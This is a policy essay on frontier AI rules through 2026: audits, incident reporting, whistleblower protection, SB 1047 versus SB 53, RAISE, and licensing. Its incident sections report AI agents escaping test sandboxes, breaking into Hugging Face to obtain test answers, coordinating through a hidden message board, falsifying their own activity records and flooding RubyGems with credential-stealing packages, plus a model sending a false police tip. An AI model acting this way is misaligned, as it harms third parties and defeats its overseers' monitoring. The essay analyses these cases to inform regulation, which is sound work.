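Outside audits reached the federal level through a promise. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a two-page accord on what Trump now calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

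- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own testing incidents.

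The accord calls for an external auditor to assess whether a company's safety controls work, a broader task than in Illinois, where an auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed only that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

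The promises initially had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are also to set up their internal monitoring teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by the end of January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

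A company that misses the dates faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The task force could hardly impose one, since *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. Political pressure may still have some effect, because these companies care about their relations with the White House and the public can easily see whether they have hired anyone. But many signatories of the Seoul commitments missed their deadline, which was also easy to check.

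If the companies keep their word, several auditors will have about a year's experience with frontier developers before the Illinois duty begins, which would weaken the argument that the profession isn't ready.

Outside audits are rated "binding but not yet applied" for force in Illinois and "voluntary" under the accord. The EU Code's outside evaluations bind only companies that choose to sign it. Fidelity to the original proposals is partial in all three cases. Muehlhauser wanted independent auditors to carry out some of the safety testing, and the EU Code comes closest to requiring that. The Future of Life Institute wanted powerful systems to be certified before use, which none of these texts requires. The Illinois duty was still law in December 2026, but its durability is hard to judge before any company has had to pay for an audit or publish an unfavorable one.

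## Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

An auditor mostly sees what a company chooses to record. Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal what the records leave out, such as a model that escaped from a test or a safety team whose warnings managers ignored. Incident-reporting rules require a company to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, and whistleblower protection bars it from punishing employees who report a danger. AI safety advocates pushed for both, and SB 53 made both law in California. But other industries had similar rules long before, so the advocates don't deserve all the credit.

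### Old rules, new dangers

Muehlhauser's 2023 list included incident reporting, with aviation as one precedent. In the US aviation system, anyone can send a confidential report of a near miss to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. Aviation workers who report usually get limited immunity, according to *AI incident reporting*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Among later proposals, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also drew on other sectors' systems, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine cases from safety-critical industries.

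The deadlines in today's AI rules also have older sources. The EU Code of Practice gives companies 2, 5, 10 or 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. The 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines appear in the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems and, earlier, in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. New York's 72-hour deadline matches those in European data-protection law, the 2022 US cyber-incident law and California's vetoed SB 1047.

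AI safety research explains some of the incidents on the lists much better than older law does. The Code's five-day deadline covers a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, and SB 53 has clauses on losing control of a model or being deceived by one. These would not have come from medical-device or data-breach law. Legislators most likely took the procedure from older law and many of the dangers from the AI safety field.

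Whistleblower protection wasn't on Muehlhauser's list. It became prominent a year later, after press reports that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their equity. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to:

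- stop using such agreements to suppress criticism about risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed

Their main argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

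The letter probably helped. One signatory, William Saunders, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. The following June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Governor Newsom had appointed, recommended both whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. But the legal wording predates the letter. SB 53 protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and US law has protected federal civil servants who report a "substantial and specific danger" since 1978.

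### What companies must report

The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The definition of a serious incident is a problem because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, legislators wrote it for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is binding.

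SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

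Under SB 53, a foreign government could steal the weights of the most capable model in California without triggering a report, as long as nobody was killed or injured. The bill was broader at first. In summer 2025, Senator Wiener's office said that it would require reports of "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". Late amendments added the condition about death or injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

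| Rule | Incident | Who is told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days |
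| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | AI Office | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Office | 15 days |

Illinois's SB 315 will add its own incident-reporting duty in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the main elements of all three state laws.

According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, which can be long after it happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A company that monitors its models badly can take months to find a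 problem and still report it on time. LawAI wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that companies don't benefit from failing to look for them.

### The Hugging Face breach

The first big test of these definitions came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a network whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test, and broke into its servers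 using stolen credentials and other methods.

About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack. Some also falsified records of their own activity. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office was clearly right about three of the four categories of reportable incident. The agents attacked another company's servers and did not steal a frontier model's weights, nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

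The fourth category is less clear. Agents that falsify their own records are deceiving their developer in a way that weakens its monitoring. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is for evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking. Snow also spoke before the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation late that month. So there was an argument for reporting, but it depended on whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI thinks no developer can judge this with confidence. The reporting requirement also may not have applied, because public data doesn't confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible was above SB 53's compute threshold.

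Even a full report under SB 53 would have given the state little information. A developer has to include only the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description.

The EU's definition doesn't fit much better if read literally. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, which the agents didn't damage. But LawAI argues for reading the duty in light of its purpose of keeping regulators informed about systemic risks. The Commission's guidelines list a model's "(self-)exfiltration" as an example of a cybersecurity breach, so a model can evidently be the attacker as well as the target. On that reading, the hack was a serious breach, and OpenAI, which signed the Code, had five days to report it.

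The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved too, and the company released it on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement means the Act covers the whole incident, including what the internal model did.

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but this doesn't prove that it had to. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI's reading makes sense of the law, but until the AI Office or a court confirms it, a company that doesn't want to report an incident can reasonably argue for the literal reading.

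Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He is not a neutral source, but the text of the vetoed bill supports him. Its definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt.

### Who may speak up

SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 letter. California already protected employees who reported lawbreaking, and the new law also protects those who report a catastrophic danger, even if the danger is legal. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and brief directors and officers at least quarterly.

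But this protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a problem would have to rely on the older law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The letter's signatories also wanted protection for employees who go to the press as a last resort, which SB 53 doesn't provide.

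New York's RAISE Act had whistleblower provisions in an early version, but legislators removed them. The state's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", which made the provisions easier to drop and limited the effect of removing them. Even without an AI law, a safety researcher in New York may well have broader protection than an engineer in California.

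The EU also relied on existing law: the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to cover breaches of the Act from August 2026. The Directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and it protects public disclosure in some circumstances. But it protects reports about breaches of law, so someone who reports a danger that no rule covers may not be protected. That gap matters less in the EU than it would in most US states, because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks.

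The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would offer the broadest protection in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role, if they reported a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court, and no employment contract could waive those rights. The bill is close to what the letter's signatories wanted from governments, but Congress has not passed it.

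Law also has a limited effect on a company's culture. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Meta's written whistleblowing policy a reasonable score, but found that the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### SB 53 after a year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the public still can't tell how many incidents companies have reported. The emergency office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) and won't name the models involved (Johnson 2025, CalMatters). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

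Enforcement has also been limited. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this. Attorney General Rob Bonta has also announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. Neither case concerns a late incident report, and a case over late reporting would be difficult to bring when state officials say the best-known incident didn't qualify.

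So far, the law may mainly have produced evidence that its definition of an incident is too narrow. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to consider a wider definition that would include loss-of-control incidents like the recent ones (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include expanded incident reporting (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

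GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and independently investigating the serious ones. LawAI would base reporting on observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, instead of judgments about catastrophic risk. LawAI's change is more important because a company can usually tell whether its model broke into someone's server. A badly drafted definition can stall a reporting scheme for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed the 2022 cyber-incident law, there was still no settled definition of what companies had to report.

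Wider reporting rules for frontier developers would still miss many incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such an attack could happen without any large developer knowing about it.

The broadest official definition of an incident is in voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer reports that nobody outside the company has to be affected, and that the guidance also provides channels for sharing near misses. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly count as a control incident. The White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents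 immediately, but it can't compel them to do so.

The legal force of incident reporting is "binding and applied" in the EU and California, and "binding but not yet applied" in New York and Illinois. Fidelity to the proposals is partial, because California kept the confidentiality that Muehlhauser wanted but left most close calls out of the reporting duty. Durability is good, and the pressure in California is now to widen that duty.

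California's whistleblower protection is "binding and applied". It partly matches the 2024 letter, and its durability is good. The EU's protection has the same force, though it comes mostly from a directive that predates the letter by five years. The federal bill and the provisions removed from New York's bill are both rated "none" for force.

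## What California and New York struck out

On 29 September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would probably have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face breach. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, and two of the three groups that sponsored the first also sponsored the second. The two bills are the closest thing to a controlled experiment in AI legislation, because the author, state and governor stayed the same while the text changed a great deal.

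### The two California texts

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that both chambers passed with SB 53, the law Newsom signed. The sources are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy of the model it controls | None |
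| Computing clusters | Operators must identify customers who could train a covered model, and be able to shut off their machines | None |
| Before training | Security, shutdown capability and a written safety protocol | No separate duties |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report |
| Framework | Must meet a legal duty of reasonable care | Company chooses the content and must follow it |
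| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

The main duty in SB 53 is the framework, which requires less of developers than the protocol in SB 1047. The earlier bill required protections that, if carried out, would amount to reasonable care against a catastrophe, and developers had to describe them precisely enough for an outsider to check. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to ten topics and then do what it has described, however little that is.

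SB 53's requirements also start later in a model's development. Nothing has to be in place before training begins, though the framework it requires must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.

SB 53's penalties are much weaker than SB 1047's after a disaster, but slightly stronger against a company that breaks its own rules without endangering anyone. For a model that cost $500 million in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, but only if the violation harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, a developer that ignored its own protocol could have faced a court order but not this fine. Under SB 53, it can be fined up to $1 million.

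One large item, CalCompute, stayed in both bills. It is a planned public computing cluster that would give academics and start-ups access to the kind of hardware the big developers have.

### The shutdown duty

The last of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas in 2023 was a way to quickly shut down large computing clusters and training runs. SB 1047 would have required both the developer and the company that owned the machines to have one, without giving state officials control of it. The developer would also have had to state in advance when it would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

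Critics called the "kill switch" technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The open-source objection had some basis in the June 2024 draft, which defined a shutdown as stopping "a covered model" without limiting this to models the developer controlled. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *SB 1047* (2024) that the duty applied only to those models, and the final text made this explicit. The bill would not have required developers to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, which they have no way to do.

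The technical objection is weak for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but stronger for one that has copied itself elsewhere, the case that worries safety researchers most. The developer would arguably no longer control such a copy, though, so the duty might not have applied to it.

Wiener didn't propose a shutdown duty again. In July 2025, SB 53 briefly included a much milder version that only required companies to disclose whether they could shut a model down (Bennett, 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*), but the signed law doesn't contain even that. CSIS found no shutdown duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and reports that EU legislators, even those who wanted the strictest rules, never considered one. The shutdown duty's force is therefore "none", though SB 1047 would have given it high fidelity.

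### How SB 1047 took shape

Wiener carried the bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Senate passed it 32–1 in May 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reports that Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and many AI start-ups also criticized it.

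The bill was tougher that spring than the version Newsom received. Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and certify their compliance to a new Frontier Model Division. Wiener accepted a long list of changes on 15 August, some of them from Anthropic. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained them on behalf of the Action Fund. The main ones were:

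- "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, replaced "reasonable assurance".
- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and an existing agency took over its most important work.
- Civil penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or imminent danger.
- False statements of compliance no longer counted as perjury.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's model was exempt.

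Before it was amended, SB 1047 required developers to send the division their full safety protocols and audit reports. Because the amendments removed the division, they instead required developers to publish redacted copies and give the attorney general access to the originals. Publication, which became the core of SB 53, was thus added to SB 1047 late, as a substitute for a regulator.

Anthropic then gave the bill guarded support. It had originally objected that a state body would issue detailed instructions and punish companies before any harm occurred, which it thought too inflexible for such a young technology. Anthropic still worried that the existing agency could set binding requirements for auditors, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

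### What the veto message criticised

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors".

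Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 are a poor guide to what changed in SB 53. The new law still selects models by training compute, and its duties still don't depend on where a company deploys them. It dropped the shutdown duty, the duties on computing clusters and the duties that applied before training, although Newsom had not singled out any of them for criticism. It also lowered the maximum penalty, even though he had asked for severe consequences.

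The cost to industry was probably a bigger concern than Newsom's veto message suggests. Newsom mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation, but CalChamber (2024) made it its main argument, saying that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Most of the later cuts make sense as responses to that complaint.

The legislature did not block either bill. SB 1047 got 48 votes in the Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). SB 53 got 45, with seven against, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

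### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state Supreme Court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment. They took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June.

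The report's principle was "trust but verify". It drew on the history of tobacco and energy companies, which knew their products could do harm long before the public did. AI developers likewise know the most about their own models, so the experts wanted them to disclose how they assess and address risks. The report also recommended incident reporting, wider protection for whistleblowers, and risk assessments by outsiders, since a company can disclose only the risks it has looked for.

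They also gave Newsom a way to accept the compute threshold. The passages Bennett quotes describe training compute as an imperfect measure that might still work as an easy-to-apply first filter. The experts wanted the state to be able to change the threshold or replace the measure.

The report endorsed no bill, but Wiener used it to expand SB 53. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 in May, when it was mainly about CalCompute and whistleblowers. In July he added safety protocols, reports on new models and incident reporting. The Assembly's privacy committee then added the audits and the shutdown disclosure.

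Legislators had removed much of this by September. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Besides removing the audits, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer and barred cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, and could send the state confidential summaries instead. A company that released a model despite a catastrophic risk no longer had to explain why.

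The expert report explains the July bill better than it explains the law, because the September amendments weakened the outside assessment and adaptable thresholds the experts had wanted. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) still presented the law as building on the report. In the same announcement, the three leaders wrote more carefully that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

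### Who changed sides

Anthropic was the only large developer that clearly changed its position. It first sought amendments to SB 1047, then gave cautious support, and later openly backed SB 53. The trade associations' positions barely changed. The Chamber of Progress opposed both bills, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet softened only to "oppose unless amended".

The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists only trade and business groups as opponents. The absence of AI developers from the list is weak evidence that they accepted the bill, because a company can let its trade association object on its behalf. But it does make the bill easier to sign, because a governor can point out that no leading developer is listed as an opponent.

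The Chamber of Progress also asked for a threshold based on a model's capabilities, deployment and uses. Newsom had demanded something similar a year earlier, but he signed the bill without it.

### What else changed in a year

The comparison shows that opposition from trade groups was not enough to prevent a signature. It can't show which deleted clauses mattered, because so many were removed together. For example, Newsom might have signed SB 53 even with a shutdown requirement.

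Circumstances also changed between the two bills. Many developers published their first safety frameworks in that period, and in SB 53's findings the legislature calls such frameworks an industry best practice. Evidence of danger had grown as well. In April 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Bennett quoted the warning to the committee. Public concern may also have grown, though the legislative analyses don't measure it.

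The federal government changed hands between Newsom's veto and his signing of SB 53. His veto message had pointed to the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the right approach. Trump had since revoked Biden's executive order, and the announcement of SB 53 cited the federal government's failure to pass a sensible AI policy as a reason for California to act. Congress had also considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That threat may have given California a reason to legislate while it still could, and a reason to keep the law mild enough not to provoke Congress.

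Finally, Wiener and his allies had learned from the first attempt, and Newsom had a stake in the second. Newsom's own experts had written the report, and Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". A governor may be more willing to sign a bill he helped shape, whatever it contains.

### New York's ban on dangerous releases

New York's RAISE Act allows a second comparison over a shorter period. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December after negotiating chapter amendments, which are changes that a governor and the legislature agree on as a condition of signing.

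| Clause | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as finally amended |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Companies covered | Those spending over $100 million on compute | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Deaths that count as a catastrophe | 100 | 50 |
| Loss of control | Not a listed risk | A listed risk |
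| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |

The June text drew heavily on SB 1047. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentages give for a model with $100 million in computing costs. The release ban also came from SB 1047. Bennett says the June bill included whistleblower protections, but the Future of Privacy Forum lists them as something SB 53 had and RAISE lacked.

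Some of the amendments strengthened New York's bill. They added loss of control to the listed risks, lowered the death toll threshold and shortened the deadline for emergencies. But they also removed the only clause that would have stopped a company from releasing a model.

CSIS thinks such bans have probably failed because industry opposed them and people found them too prescriptive. One fair objection is that "unreasonable risk" is hard to judge before anything has gone wrong, so a developer could learn what it meant only in court. But without a ban, a company can truthfully report that its model poses a catastrophic risk and release it anyway, as long as its own framework allows this. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, no American authority could have made it do so, as CSIS points out, and a rival with the same model might have sold it.

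A ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk failed in California through a veto and in New York through amendment. The two results are not independent, because Hochul was negotiating after Newsom had signed a law without such a ban. The ban has no force in US law. The Seoul commitments and the EU Code contain voluntary versions that leave the company to judge the risk.

### SB 53 as a template

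CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with RAISE and the Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, quickly moving towards it once California had passed a law the industry could accept. Both adopted SB 53's $500 million revenue test and its figure of 50 deaths, and both require companies only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The two numbers are arbitrary, so New York and Massachusetts very likely took them from California.

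SB 53's influence on the larger choices is less certain. The same few companies lobbied in each state, and many of the same advocates worked on each bill, so they might have reached similar compromises and dropped the release ban wherever it came up, even without SB 53 as a model. A template mainly saves effort, because a legislator who copies it can point to a law already in force, and a company that has complied once has little reason to fight the same duties again.

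Illinois added to the template, mainly by requiring a yearly audit, while New York did not go beyond it, at least on the release ban.

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its section on frontier models uses the same main elements as the state laws. The draft would also pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, which would stop states from adding to those elements as Illinois did.

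Michigan's HB 4668 will be a useful test of lock-in. It still requires an outside check, and it covers models that cost as little as $5 million in computing power if the developer has spent more than $100 million in a year. If legislators replace those clauses with disclosure duties and a $500 million revenue threshold, the case for lock-in will be stronger. If they keep the outside check, Michigan will have followed Illinois.

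## Licensing, liability and pauses

The state laws on frontier models let developers decide whether to train or release one. In 2023 many people, including the chief executive of OpenAI, thought a government should decide.

### Licensing in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, with tests for abilities such as self-replication. Later that month, Microsoft called for licensing the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Muehlhauser had put licensing on his list in April, and in July Anderljung and colleagues treated it as an option for the highest-risk activities.

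The high point came in September, when Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee, published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Licensed companies would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

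Licensing had the support of research papers, a senator from each party and the best-known company in the field, but no US state or federal statute requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. Even SB 1047 would have let developers release a model without prior approval, though the attorney general could have sued afterwards. CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals failed while those mirroring industry practice became law, and companies were not already doing anything similar to licensing.

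The EU's AI Act doesn't require a licence for large models, although the European Commission can restrict or recall one that breaks the rules. Since August 2023, China has required many generative AI services to undergo a security assessment before public launch. That rule mainly helps the government control online content, and AI safety researchers had little influence on it.

The early American supporters have since retreated. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Hawley and Blumenthal moved to a milder bill, and in September 2026 they were pressing for a vote on it, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The bill would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model, but the model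 would not have to pass.

### Objections and replies

In 2023, critics of licensing most often complained of regulatory capture, saying that large companies were asking for a rule only large companies could afford to follow. Altman proposed setting the threshold high enough to exempt start-ups and smaller open-source projects. That would spare them the cost of compliance, but large companies could still influence the regulator. An agency that licensed half a dozen firms would depend on them for expertise, and might well base its standards on what they already did.

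Supporters of open models worried that licensing officials would be tempted to refuse them, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published and officials would have to judge every later use in advance. Advocates of licensing reply that this is why somebody should check models before release. They are right about the most dangerous models, but refusals would also hurt outside researchers and smaller companies, which rely on open models and would otherwise depend on a few large firms.

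The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has agreed on the tests. A drug regulator can ask for a trial and look at how many patients recovered. An AI regulator might get results like those Anthropic described in 2026, which could not show whether the risk was low or high, and would then have no good basis for approving or refusing the model. Regulators could instead license the developer by checking its security, staff and testing programme, much as aviation regulators certify an airline. Most of the conditions that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed were of this kind. They would catch a careless company, but they wouldn't show whether a careful company's new model was safe.

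A fourth objection has become more pressing under Trump. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power", whatever its designers intended. The Cato Institute (2026) considered the risk of retaliation especially high for a product that people use to create expressive content. A statute could reduce that risk with published standards and appeals to a court. Washington gained control over releases in 2026 without either safeguard.

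### Release approval without a licensing law

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 was supposed to rule licensing out. The White House had called off a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier, when the draft proposed voluntary prescreening of AI products, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps a voluntary process with three steps:

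1. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

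The order adds that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Within a month, officials were deciding who could use new models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and it lifted the restriction less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information relayed by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch,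 and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the limited launch.

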